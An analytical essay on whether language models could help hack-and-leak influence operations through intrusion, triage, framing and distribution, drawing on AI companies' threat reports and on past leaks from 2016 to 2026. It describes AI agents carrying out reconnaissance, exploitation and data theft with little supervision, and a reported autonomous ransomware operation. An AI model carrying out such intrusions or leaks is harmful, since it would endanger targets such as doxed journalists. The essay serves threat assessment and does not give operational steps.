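# Could language models assist hack-and-leak influence operations end to end?

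## What a hack-and-leak operation is and how AI assistance is measured

In a hack-and-leak operation, someone breaks into an account, a device or a network, copies private material and publishes it to harm the target or to influence opinion. The best-known case is from the 2016 US presidential election, when Russian intelligence agencies obtained and spread documents from the Democratic National Committee. The practice predates that election, and states are not the only suspects. Uren (2024) noted that the FBI was investigating a consultancy that worked for ExxonMobil over its alleged role in an operation against environmental activists.

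In a smaller example from July 2025, Handala Hack Team, a group many analysts connect to Iran's intelligence services, claimed to have broken into the systems of Iran International, a Farsi-language broadcaster based outside Iran. The group posted identity documents of five of the broadcaster's journalists on its website, in some cases with intimate photographs. The material then spread through X, Facebook, Instagram, Telegram and Iranian news sites. RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit, tracked the operation in *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots* and counted from 1 to 225,000 views, depending on the platform.

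Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and run code, read large archives and draft text in many languages. A hack-and-leak operation needs all of those skills. It is harder to establish whether the models have made such operations faster, larger or more effective, because the people who publish evidence often measure different things.

### Espionage, extortion, whistleblowing and forgery

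Shires (2019) observed in *Hack-and-leak operations* that cybersecurity specialists tend to concentrate on the intrusion and set aside the public debate that follows, while media scholars do the reverse. Shires argued for treating the combination as its own category, which requires defining what the category includes.

Spies usually keep the data they steal rather than publish it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a recent example in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report, which is an AI company's published account of misuse that it found on its own service and stopped. Anthropic gives each actor a GTG number (for "Generative Threat Group"). GTG-20006, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, much of it from Ukrainian and other European targets. Anthropic describes no attempt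 to publish any of it, but whoever holds the data could still decide to leak it later.

Extortionists also threaten to publish stolen data, and sometimes do, but their goal is money. GTG-50014, Anthropic's name for a set of suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. The scheme did not require the public to read the documents or think worse of anyone because of them.

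Whistleblowers and hackers may both release documents to the public, but a whistleblower typically has inside knowledge of the wrongdoing, while a hacker breaks in to get the documents. Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist who studies hackers, drew this distinction in Limn, where she described the "public interest hack" as a leak combined with an intrusion that the hackers openly advertise. In practice the distinction is easy to blur, and people on both sides have reasons to do so. Shires's later article, *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020), examined four operations in US politics between 2016 and 2019 and found that "activist" cover was a useful disguise for the leaker. Journalists and lawyers may obscure that an apparent leak came from a hack. Victims may falsely say they were hacked to avoid scrutiny or support an insurance claim.

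Pure forgery needs no intrusion. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reported that Russian operators working on Latin America had used ChatGPT to create fake documents made to look leaked. A tainted leak is an intermediate case, in which the operator mixes altered or forged documents with authentic ones. It counts as hack-and-leak because the authentic documents are stolen, and they lend credibility to the false ones.

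Real groups do not always fit these categories. RRM Canada noted suggestions that Handala was also charging for access to some of the intimate images. DomainTools' *MrHex* traced a network of online personas that began as a small marketplace for stolen data and grew into an Iran-aligned hack-and-leak operation. Classifying such cases by motive requires judgement, and the motive can change during an operation.

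### The four stages

A hack-and-leak operation has four stages. In intrusion, the operator gains access to an account, device or network and copies data. In triage, the operator sorts the stolen material to find what is worth publishing. In framing, the operator gives the selected documents a story, a headline and an apparent source. In distribution, the operator releases the material to an audience.

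The amount of work at each stage varies widely between operations. Photographs of passports need almost no triage, while a mailbox of 15,000 messages needs a lot. A lone French-speaking hacktivist (Anthropic's GTG-50029) took a mailbox of that size during a 2026 campaign against European political parties and media. A model that reads quickly could save an operator weeks on such a mailbox but no time on the photographs.

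### Three meanings of "end to end"

The claim that AI can assist such an operation "end to end" could mean three quite different things.

The weakest version of the end-to-end claim is that AI helps somewhat at every stage of a hack-and-leak operation. One well-documented case per stage is enough to establish this, and the cases can come from unrelated operators. A spy who used a model to sort stolen mail and a propagandist who used one to write headlines would each count as evidence for one stage, even if neither ever ran a hack-and-leak operation.

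A stronger version of the claim is that a single operator uses AI at all four stages of the same operation. The pooled cases are not enough to show this. Someone has to trace one operation from the break-in to the published documents and find AI use at every stage, which is hard for any one company to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) warned that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, might see an operator drafting posts while another company, or nobody, sees the intrusion.

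The strongest version of the claim is that an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction, runs the whole operation. Evidence for this has to include a record of who decided what, because a person may have been steering throughout even if AI was used at every stage. Anthropic describes a wide range of autonomy in its own cases. Some actors used Claude as a conversational engineering assistant. Others had it run commands on victims' networks while a human made each targeting decision. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and theft against several victims in parallel, for hours or days, with minimal supervision, though people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

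*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. The case is relevant to the intrusion stage of a hack-and-leak operation but much less so to the later stages, because a ransomware operator has to frighten one victim into paying and does not have to find a document that a newspaper would print.

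Anthropic found that several of the most serious compromises in its 2026 report came from operations in which a human directed every step, so the AI's degree of autonomy is not a reliable measure of an operation's danger.

### Uplift

Uplift is what an actor achieves with AI beyond what the same actor would have achieved without it. An investigator can observe what a hacker did with Claude, but must estimate what that hacker would have done in the same month without it by using a control group, comparing with an earlier period, or making an informed guess.

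Anthropic looks at uplift through three measures, which it calls speed, scale and depth. Its cases give some idea of what each one covers:

- **Speed** is how quickly the work gets done. In one breach of an enterprise software company, GTG-50014 went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.
- **Scale** is how much an operator can take on at once. GTG-50029 tracked 42 target organisations and got inside at least 14 of them, apparently as one person.
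- **Depth** is how far the operator can get into an unfamiliar system. Anthropic reports that operators often did not understand the environments they had entered and left the specifics to the model.

These figures all describe what happened with AI. For what would have happened without it, Anthropic offers its investigators' judgement that such campaigns would previously have needed teams of skilled operators. That is plausible, but measuring uplift requires a slightly different comparison, between what a person did with a model and what the same person would have done without one. Without a model, the lone hacktivist might have found collaborators, attacked only three organisations (the campaign tracked 42), or given up, and each alternative implies a different amount of uplift.

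*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that attackers use language models to speed up their work but rarely for new kinds of attack. Anthropic likewise writes that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. Any uplift here comes mostly from doing familiar things with less labour.

Occasionally an operation gives some evidence of what happens when a model refuses to help. OpenAI banned an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider effort had at least hundreds of staff and was running Chinese AI models on its own machines, so the refusal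 removed only one of the AI products available to it. The case therefore doesn't show whether AI in general made a difference. A single company can directly estimate only the uplift from its own product.

### The Breakout Scale

Uplift concerns what the operator can do. To measure how far the result spreads, most threat reports use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020. It applies to influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind them. Outsiders seldom know what such an operation was trying to achieve, so Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* relies on what they can observe as soon as the content appears, namely which platforms and communities it reached and who repeated it.

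Category One operations stay within one community on one platform. OpenAI gave this rating to a network on X that spread false claims about a breach of ChatGPT user data. Category Two covers one community on several platforms, or several communities on one. Anthropic gave this rating to a French advertising agency's network. The network had published at least 8,913 articles through about 70 fake news sites, but almost no real readers had engaged with them. In Category Three, content spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed the International Burke Institute, a sham "expert community", at the lower end of this category.

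An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream outlets carry its content beyond social media. Anthropic rated a Russian operation in the Central African Republic at this level because a radio station broadcast its material daily. Category Five requires amplification by prominent individuals such as celebrities or political candidates. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given this rating to the Latin American operation with the fake leaks, which it calls "Dark Clark", the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. An operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence. The last condition is a little odd, since a call for violence can appear in a post that hardly anyone reads.

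Different companies seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI describes Category Three as including some signs of breakout to authentic audiences. Anthropic gave the same rating to a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, though it said it had found no evidence that the content reached an audience beyond the channels and accounts where it appeared. A one-category difference between two companies' cases should therefore not carry much weight.

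The scale has larger problems when applied to hack-and-leak operations. It measures spread rather than effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only as a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened otherwise. By that standard, a Breakout rating is an intermediate measure. The scale also suits operations designed to go viral, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out, and works less well for those that do not need a large audience. For example, publishing a journalist's passport and home country papers can endanger the journalist even if only a few hundred people see them, if those people include someone who would do the journalist harm.

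A high rating does not mean that AI did much of the work. "Dark Clark" is rated near the top of the scale, yet Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's finding that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign content. The fake documents were an exception, and some of them circulated. But much of the operation's published research came from people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

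### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about real misuse comes from AI companies' threat reports. Their main advantage is that the company can read what the operator typed. Their most obvious blind spot is activity on other services. The company can no longer see an operator who switches to a rival's chatbot or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use outside its developer's monitoring.

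Anthropic says it also loses visibility into an influence operation once the operation is live, and then depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms. Sometimes the only figures available come from the operator. For example, the dashboard of a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia showed engagement in the millions for one official's account. Anthropic could not verify the numbers, and the platform's builders had a strong incentive to make them look impressive.

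Anthropic describes its published cases as the "most notable and novel" activity it has found and warns that they are not typical, so nobody can use them to work out how common AI-assisted operations are or how often they fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that incident reports and threat intelligence on cyberattacks rarely let analysts attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because something unrelated may have caused it.

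OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute is unusually useful for measuring uplift because it separates what the operators did with ChatGPT from what they did without it. ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the institute, but 34 of the 36 website articles that OpenAI sampled were copies of work published elsewhere, so most of the institute's apparent authority came from plagiarism. Similarly, some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was a likelier explanation than the text.

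Experiments can provide the control group that threat reports lack, but they usually measure one task at a time. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies on limited topics. They used surveys or experiments to test, for example, whether people could tell AI-written content from human writing.

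Success rates on single tasks do not directly show how often a whole operation would succeed. If an agent succeeded at each of the four stages 80% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would complete all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). But a human helper could rescue many of those failed runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that cyber evaluations can understate real risk when a model gets stuck on something a person could easily handle. They can also understate it when testers fail to draw out everything the model can do.

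Only past campaigns show the full course of an operation, from the theft to the public reaction. Most took place before capable language models existed, so they provide no evidence of AI assistance, but they are valuable as a rough baseline. Lai and colleagues write that most work on known influence operations consists of unsystematic case studies, whereas online fraud had records of financial losses from before generative AI. *The Simulation of Scandal* warns against relying too heavily on the 2016 case in particular, and describes even that operation's exact impact as hard to pinpoint.

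### Company interests and outside checks

The companies that write threat reports have a stake in what they report. They benefit from looking vigilant, and it does not hurt them if their models seem powerful. When OpenAI reported on Chinese influence campaigns that targeted OpenAI and the building of US data centres, CyberScoop pointed out that a company raising money to build data centres was not a neutral party. But OpenAI did not exaggerate. It rated the campaigns at Categories One and Two and did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind American opposition to data centres. The field is also small. Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper with Lai, is a principal investigator at OpenAI and wrote the data-centre report.

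Anthropic states that, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none of the misuse in its 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. An outside reader cannot tell whether this is because the safeguards on those models worked or because the misuse was harder to find.

Outsiders have checked parts of several cases. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the Central African operation and independently confirmed who was involved. Microsoft had already described a method that GTG-20006 used to steal data through hotel wifi networks. After OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute, whose website claimed UNICEF as a partner, CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reported that UNICEF denied the partnership.

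Checks like these establish that an operation existed, and sometimes who ran it. They don't show how much of the work the AI did, because the transcripts stay with the company. Broader comparisons by independent researchers come closer to answering that question. *Cheap Tricks*, by the social media analysis firm Graphika, examined several AI-enabled influence operations and found that production had become faster and larger in scale, while the quality and sophistication of the content remained low.

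## What past campaigns show about where the work and the effect lay

Past campaigns, in which people did all the work, show which stages took the most effort and which determined whether the operation achieved anything. If these were different stages, AI could save an operator a lot of effort without making the operation much more effective.

### The Democratic emails, 2016

The most detailed account of this work from the inside is *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), in which a District of Columbia grand jury indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. No court has tried the case, so the claims remain allegations. The indictment describes one GRU unit that did most of the hacking and another that helped release and promote the stolen documents.

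From March 2016 the officers used phishing emails to try to trick more than 300 people connected to Hillary Clinton's campaign and two Democratic Party committees into giving away their passwords. They sent one to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta, on 19 March, and two days later they had over 50,000 of his emails.

The committees' networks were harder to break into. In April the officers used an employee's password to enter the network of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, and from there they moved into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). They installed custom malware, reached about 33 DNC computers and copied thousands of emails from the mail server at the end of May. After a security company disabled the malware, the officers spent more than seven hours trying to reconnect to it and failed.

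The indictment describes little triage. The officers searched one hacked computer for words such as "hillary", "cruz" and "trump" and copied selected folders, including one on the Benghazi investigations. They seem to have been unsure what Americans would find interesting. Posing as a hacker called Guccifer 2.0, they asked a person in contact with Donald Trump's campaign about a Democratic document on voter turnout, and the person replied "pretty standard".

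WikiLeaks had a clearer idea of what it wanted and asked Guccifer 2.0 to send anything related to Clinton before the Democratic convention. It hoped to exploit the conflict between Clinton's supporters and those of Bernie Sanders. The handover took three weeks, partly because the first attempts to transfer the files failed. WikiLeaks confirmed on 18 July that it had the archive and published over 20,000 emails and other documents on 22 July, three days before the convention. Those four days left little time to read the files, so reporters and members of the public probably did much of the triage after publication.

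The GRU used invented identities to frame the leaks. It presented its website DCLeaks as the work of American hacktivists, and after the DNC publicly blamed Russia for the hack, it created Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian. On the day of Guccifer's first post, officers spent up to 37 minutes searching for English phrases that then appeared in the post, such as "worldwide known" and "think twice about".

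DCLeaks received over a million page views before it closed in 2017, but mainstream coverage brought the material to a much larger audience. *Why The New York Times, Washington Post, and Politico won't print leaked* (Bauder, 2024) mentions a BBC list of 18 revelations from the emails and a Vox article about Podesta's advice on making risotto. DNC chair Debbie Wasserman Schultz announced her resignation two days after the July release. WikiLeaks published Podesta's emails in about 33 batches between 7 October and 7 November, the eve of the election.

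The GRU had held Podesta's mailbox for 200 days when the first batch of emails came out, so a lack of access clearly did not delay that part of the campaign.

### The Macron files, 2017

The hackers who targeted Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign had much less time. Jeangène Vilmer (2019), in *The Macron Leaks Operation*, reports that phishing attacks on the campaign began by December 2016 and succeeded against at least five of Macron's colleagues. The newest stolen email was dated 24 April 2017. The files appeared online on 5 May, eleven days later and two days before the final vote. Jeangène Vilmer puts the leak at 15 gigabytes, including 21,075 emails.

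The Macron leak came hours before a legally required 44-hour silence, when candidates could not make public statements. The files spread from an anonymous forum to American far-right Twitter accounts, and WikiLeaks then brought them to an international audience. The hashtag #MacronLeaks reached 47,000 tweets in three and a half hours and almost half a million within a day. Nearly 18,000 automated accounts took part, according to one analysis.

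The leak was less successful than those numbers suggest. By the next morning, many of the tweets were mocking the leak or linking it to Russia. A Belgian researcher, Nicolas Vanderbiest, later found that 76% of the 1,654 accounts most involved in spreading it were not French.

The content was also poor. Jeangène Vilmer found nothing incriminating in the authentic files and thinks the hackers altered some of them for this reason, making the release a tainted leak. One folder was labelled with Macron's name and the current month but held old papers about unrelated business, some from 2002, when he was a student. Berlin Policy Journal adds that the forged emails were so absurd that they threatened to discredit the whole release. It also says the campaign, which was mostly in English, showed little understanding of France. For example, those behind it expected a rumour that Macron was gay to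 scandalise voters.

Other explanations give more credit to the defenders. The Atlantic Council's *How to weather a hack* summarises Jeangène Vilmer's argument that preparation by the government and the campaign contributed to the failure, alongside the leakers' mistakes. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* emphasises the single large release, which news organisations could not verify quickly. The release let the leakers dominate the online conversation at first, but left journalists little they could responsibly print before the vote.

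I am therefore wary of any single explanation, but triage was at least one limit. A faster reader could have gone through the mailboxes in the time available, but could not have found a scandal if they contained none.

It is also unclear how many groups were involved. An anonymous user posted forged documents about a supposed Macron bank account on 3 May and announced further material shortly before the main leak. Investigators connected that user to American neo-Nazi circles. A security company had attributed the earlier phishing to APT28, a hacking group run by the GRU. Jeangène Vilmer warns against assuming that one actor ran the rumours, the hack and the leak. France waited eight years to name anyone. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) blamed APT28 for a series of attacks. Daily Sabah (2025) reported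 that these included the one on Macron's campaign.

### The UK-US trade papers, 2019

The third campaign comes close to a before-and-after test of the effect of distribution. In October 2019, an anonymous user posted on Reddit 451 pages of British government papers about trade talks with the United States, and hardly anyone noticed them for about five weeks.

On 27 November, two weeks before a general election, the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn presented the papers at a press conference as evidence that the National Health Service was up for sale. They became national news that day. The same documents had already been public, so the difference was who drew attention to them. There is no indication that Corbyn knew where they came from.

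Reddit connected the posts to a Russian influence campaign in December 2019. Reuters reported in 2020 that hackers had taken the papers from former trade minister Liam Fox's email account, which they had entered several times between July and October 2019. In 2023 the British government attributed the theft to a group run by the FSB, Russia's security service. The Conservatives won the election with a majority of 80 seats.

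### Two leaks offered to journalists, 2024 and 2026

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* alleges that in 2024, hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into personal accounts of people connected with Trump's campaign. It dates the first successful break-ins to about May. Iran denies the allegations.

The hackers struggled to find anyone to take the material. In late June and early July, they emailed extracts to three people they believed were associated with Joe Biden's campaign, and got no reply. From 22 July, using the name "Robert", they offered documents to journalists. In one message, they suggested that the information was worth a good article "with your narration", in effect asking the reporter to do the framing.

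Politico received a 271-page file that the campaign had compiled on JD Vance, then a potential running mate. Politico, The New York Times and The Washington Post reported on the suspected hack but did not publish the file. Reuters also declined material it was offered. Its spokesperson said the agency did not consider the files newsworthy, according to *Accused Iranian hackers successfully peddle stolen Trump emails*, a Reuters report published in The Business Standard.

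Scholars who approved of the decision had different reasons. Thomas Rid, who studies information warfare at Johns Hopkins University, told Bauder that a foreign attempt to influence the election seemed more newsworthy than the documents. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communications scholar who wrote a book about the 2016 hacks, worried that news organisations could not be sure who was manipulating them. Jesse Eisinger of ProPublica disagreed, arguing that the file could have shown which of Vance's past statements most concerned the campaign, and that editors had "overlearned the lesson of 2016".

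Newsrooms could delay publication but not prevent it. American Muckrakers, a small political action committee, publicly asked Robert for the documents and began publishing campaign emails on 26 September. The independent journalist Ken Klippenstein posted the research on potential running mates on Substack. Reuters later judged, in The Business Standard's *Iran-linked hackers threaten to release Trump aides' emails*, that the leaks "did not fundamentally alter" the race.

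The Vance file was largely compiled from public information, and reporters had already found many of Vance's unflattering remarks about Trump. The documents might have disappeared from the news within a few days even if every newspaper had printed them, so the big newsrooms may not have been what defeated the operation.

Robert returned in mid-2025 and claimed to have about 100 gigabytes of emails from people around Trump (Swindle, *Hackers Backed by Iran Claim to Have Stolen 100 GB of Emails*, 2025). The emails supposedly came from accounts including those of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and the political adviser Roger Stone. The US cybersecurity agency called the threat a "calculated smear campaign" (Axios, *Iran-linked hackers threaten to release emails stolen from Trump associates*, 2025). The hackers told Reuters that they were organising a sale and wanted the news agency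 to publicise it. If the claimed volume is real, they had far more material than they had managed to get published.

CikLeak, an anonymous group, was more successful with journalists in September 2026. It said it had broken into systems belonging to Russia's Central Election Commission and its contractors, and it gave internal documents and employee messages to Important Stories, an independent Russian investigative outlet. The outlet said it had authenticated the documents. The release came two days before voting began in the parliamentary election.

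Antoniuk (2026), in *Hackers claim breach of Russian election systems days before parliamentary vote*, reports that it was still unclear how far the hackers had got, or whether they had reached any system used to cast or count votes. Authenticating a document does not confirm the hackers' account of who they are or how they obtained it. CikLeak said it wanted to expose opportunities for official manipulation and did not intend to disrupt the vote. That gave Important Stories an obvious public-interest reason to look at the documents. Such a reason was harder to find for the file on Vance.

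### Handala, 2025 to 2026

Handala, a persona that appeared in December 2023 as a pro-Palestinian hacker group, usually publishes its own leaks. Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) and the US government both attribute the persona to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence.

Handala's July 2025 leak of the identity documents of Iran International's journalists came from staff members' Telegram accounts, according to JISS's *Influence Operations Disguised as Cyber Operations*. In late 2025 the group started the "Saturday Files", a weekly release of personal details of Israelis connected with the military, the defence industry and sometimes the media. According to ICT's *Bibi Gate*, it then claimed to have data from the phone of Tzachi Braverman, the Israeli prime minister's chief of staff. Handala asked its followers whether it should publish 110 pages of Braverman's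 contacts as proof, and tagged the newspaper Haaretz in the post. The hack remained unverified, but the threat to publish could still attract coverage.

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, Handala published emails from the personal account of Kash Patel, the FBI's director, and US law enforcement confirmed the breach. Axios reviewed the first batch in *Iranian government's cyber warfare gets personal* and found seemingly innocuous material from 2010 to 2019, such as travel receipts and holiday photographs. CNN had earlier reported that Iran breached Patel's communications in late 2024. If the emails came from that breach, which nobody has publicly established, the hackers waited more than a year to use them.

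According to FDD's *6 Things To Know About Handala* (2026), the group probably got into the account with usernames and passwords from old, unrelated data breaches. The leak nevertheless made international news. In 2024, editors treated the hack as more newsworthy than the documents, which frustrated Robert, who wanted people to read them. The same editorial judgement suits Handala quite well, because the group wants attention for the hack itself.

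Handala also exaggerates. After it claimed to have exposed 50 Israeli pilots involved in strikes on Iran, the researcher Erez Dassa found that the data was old, came from a job-search website and did not necessarily concern pilots. Handala also claimed to have about 100,000 emails from one official at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies and 50,000 from another. It published correspondence, which is at least some evidence of access, but the figures come from the group itself. Iranian state-affiliated media repeated many of the claims.

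Some of the potential harm does not depend on news coverage. In March 2026, Handala said it had identified the person behind Vahid Online, a popular Persian-language news channel, along with people in Iran who had sent the channel material. The Iranian news agency Tasnim said the information had led to arrests and to missile fire at the operator's supposed location. JISS does not treat the arrests as established, but notes that the threat alone could deter people from contacting such channels.

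On 6 December 2026, Handala published dozens of photographs, addresses and personal documents belonging to the Israeli politician Gadi Eisenkot and his family. Eisenkot was expected to announce that day that he had formed a government. The group threatened the family and said it also had military plans. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Iranian hackers claim access to Eisenkot's private documents, photos* that it was still unclear how the group had obtained the material, and that the leak did not necessarily mean anyone had hacked Eisenkot's own device.

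### The campaigns side by side

In the table, "theft to release" is the time from the break-in to the first publication. Where investigators know only the date of the newest stolen item, the interval starts from that date.

| Campaign | How the operators got in | Volume taken | Theft to release | Who selected the material | Who carried it to the public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
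| DNC, 2016 | An employee's password, then malware | Thousands of emails and gigabytes of files | 7 to 8 weeks for the emails | GRU searches, WikiLeaks, then reporters | WikiLeaks and mainstream media | The party chair resigned; effect on votes unknown |
| John Podesta, 2016 | Phishing | Over 50,000 emails | 200 days | WikiLeaks, then reporters | WikiLeaks and mainstream media | A month of coverage; effect on votes unknown |
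| Macron campaign, 2017 | Phishing of at least five accounts | 15 GB, including 21,075 emails | 11 days from the newest email | The leakers, with little sign of careful selection | Far-right accounts, bots and WikiLeaks | Macron won by 32 points |
| UK-US trade papers, 2019 | A former minister's email account | 451 pages published; total unknown | Up to about 3 months, then 5 weeks unnoticed | Unknown | Reddit, then Jeremy Corbyn and mainstream media | National coverage; Labour lost |
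| Trump campaign, 2024 | Stolen passwords to personal accounts | Unknown; 100 GB claimed in 2025 | About 4 months; first offered to the press after 2 | The hackers, then the publishers | American Muckrakers and Ken Klippenstein | No visible change in the race |
| Iran International staff, 2025 | Telegram accounts | Unknown | Unknown | Handala | Handala, social media, Iranian outlets; chatbots repeated it | Exposure of journalists' identity documents |
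| Kash Patel, 2026 | Probably old leaked passwords | Unknown; first batch covers 2010 to 2019 | Unknown, possibly over a year | Handala | Handala and international media | Wide coverage, no damaging revelation in the first batch |
| Gadi Eisenkot, 2026 | Unknown | Dozens of items published | Unknown | Handala | Handala and Israeli media | Threats against the family; too recent for other effects |
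| CikLeak, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | CikLeak and Important Stories | Important Stories and CikLeak's website | Documents authenticated; depth of access unclear |

Most of the "unknown" cells are in the recent rows because prosecutors and scholars have had years to reconstruct the 2016 and 2017 operations, while much of what outsiders know about Handala's operations comes from Handala itself.

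### How cheap was access?

The table mostly supports the view that getting in took little effort. Attackers used stolen or reused passwords to get into Podesta's mailbox, the Macron accounts, the Trump campaign accounts and probably Patel's mailbox. No one has shown that any of those break-ins required a previously unknown software flaw. JISS describes Handala's methods as relatively simple and opportunistic.

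The table is hard to generalise from because it includes only operations that got as far as a leak. Case studies rarely cover failed attempts, such as a phishing email that the target ignored, so breaking in may look easier than it is. The GRU targeted over 300 people in 2016, and the Justice Department says that some of the Iranian hackers' attempts failed.

The second problem is that the DNC operation took considerable labour, even though it began with a password. It involved weeks of malware management and dozens of computers. The indictment also alleges that the officers laundered more than $95,000 to pay for servers, internet domains and other expenses, which is little money for a state but a lot for a lone activist. Access to an organisation's network takes more labour and money than access to a personal mailbox, which takes little of either.

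Operators who will accept any embarrassing mailbox also have an easier job than those who want a particular one, because they can wait for someone to make a mistake. FDD describes Handala as choosing targets of opportunity.

### Did uptake by news media decide the effect?

The trade papers are the best evidence that distribution was the limit, at least on reach. The same documents had almost no audience on Reddit and a national audience once a party leader and the press took them up. Intrusion, triage and framing were finished by then, so the difference must have come from distribution.

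The usual example, the contrast between 2016 and 2024, is weaker evidence because much else changed besides the newsrooms' decisions. In 2016 WikiLeaks published the Democratic emails, so each editor knew that competitors could use them. Jamieson told Bauder that this increased the pressure to publish, and that some outlets misrepresented the material, making it look worse for Clinton. Trump's campaign also encouraged coverage. In 2024 Robert approached newsrooms privately, so each could decline without seeing the story appear everywhere else the same day. The documents differed too, since the 2016 emails contained internal arguments and private opinions, while much of the Vance file was a collection of his public statements.

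*The Simulation of Scandal*, by James Shires, treats a hack-and-leak as an attempt to direct the public's moral judgement against the target. This helps explain why uptake matters so much. A scandal needs people who are willing to be scandalised, and usually someone they trust to tell them they should be. The operator can supply the documents but doesn't control the audience or the people it trusts.

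However, a leak can be widely taken up and still have little effect. #MacronLeaks spread very widely, but there was no scandal to connect it to, and it spread mostly among people who could not vote in France. The emails of Patel, the FBI's director, received worldwide coverage but revealed little more than that he had been on holiday.

Operations meant to frighten particular people, like the Iran International leak, don't need to reach a wide audience, but publicity can still help the operator indirectly. Recorded Future argues that media coverage during the 2026 war gave Handala unusual global recognition, and that Iran's intelligence ministry then used the name to recruit people for physical attacks.

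I therefore think the limiting stage varied between campaigns. Distribution limited the leak of the trade papers, and distribution or weak material limited the leak of the Trump documents. The Macron leakers had too little usable material and almost no time to build a story around it. The 2016 campaign overcame its main limit when WikiLeaks and then the mainstream press took the material. Handala can usually publish without help, so it is more often limited by a lack of material as sensitive as it claims to have. Nobody outside the group knows enough to say what limited CikLeak.

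### Effects on votes

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many votes any of these leaks changed, because their effects are hard to separate from those of other news. On 7 October 2016, US intelligence agencies publicly blamed Russia for the hacks, The Washington Post released a recording of Trump boasting about groping women, and WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's emails. Three weeks later, the FBI's director told Congress about newly found emails that might be relevant to the investigation of Clinton. Polls taken that month reflect all of these events together.

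Jamieson's book, *Cyberwar*, makes the fullest case that the hacks mattered. It argues that the leaked emails influenced voters more through the press than through WikiLeaks, because reporters used the material in their coverage and debate moderators used it in questions to Clinton. Fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the election, so a very small shift could have been enough, but a shift that small is far below what polls can detect. The evidence is consistent both with the leaks having decided the election and with their having changed almost nothing.

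The other elections are easier to interpret, but only because the margins were large. CCDCOE's *French presidential election leak (2017)* notes that polls already gave Macron 62 to 63% when the files came out. He won by 32 points, with about 66% of the vote, so the leak is unlikely to have hurt him much. This doesn't show that the leak helped him, since polls are often wrong by a few points for unrelated reasons. Labour lost in 2019, so the trade papers did not win it the election, but they may have moved some votes.

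Jeangène Vilmer calls the Macron leak a failure because the election result did not match the attackers' aim. I think this is a poor way to judge such operations, because it would make the 2016 operation a success even if the emails changed no votes, and almost any leak against Macron a failure, given his lead of about 25 points. A reporter's judgement that the 2024 leaks did not fundamentally alter the race is sensible, but it is not a measurement of their effect.

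Researchers can determine with some confidence how often a hashtag appeared, which accounts spread it and how many articles used the stolen material. They can also test in an experiment whether reading a leaked email changes someone's opinion of a candidate. Neither kind of study shows what would have happened in the election without the leak.

### Where AI use is documented

The campaigns of 2016, 2017 and 2019 predate capable language models. In its account of the 2024 operation, the Justice Department describes fake login pages and impersonation but does not mention AI. ICT reproduces an AI-generated image that Handala posted to announce its supposed hack of Braverman's phone. This is a small but documented use of AI in framing, and a picture editor could have done the same job. JISS and FDD describe no use of AI in the group's break-ins or its selection of documents. The chatbots that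 repeated the Iran International leak belonged to other companies, and repeating a public leak is different from helping to produce it.

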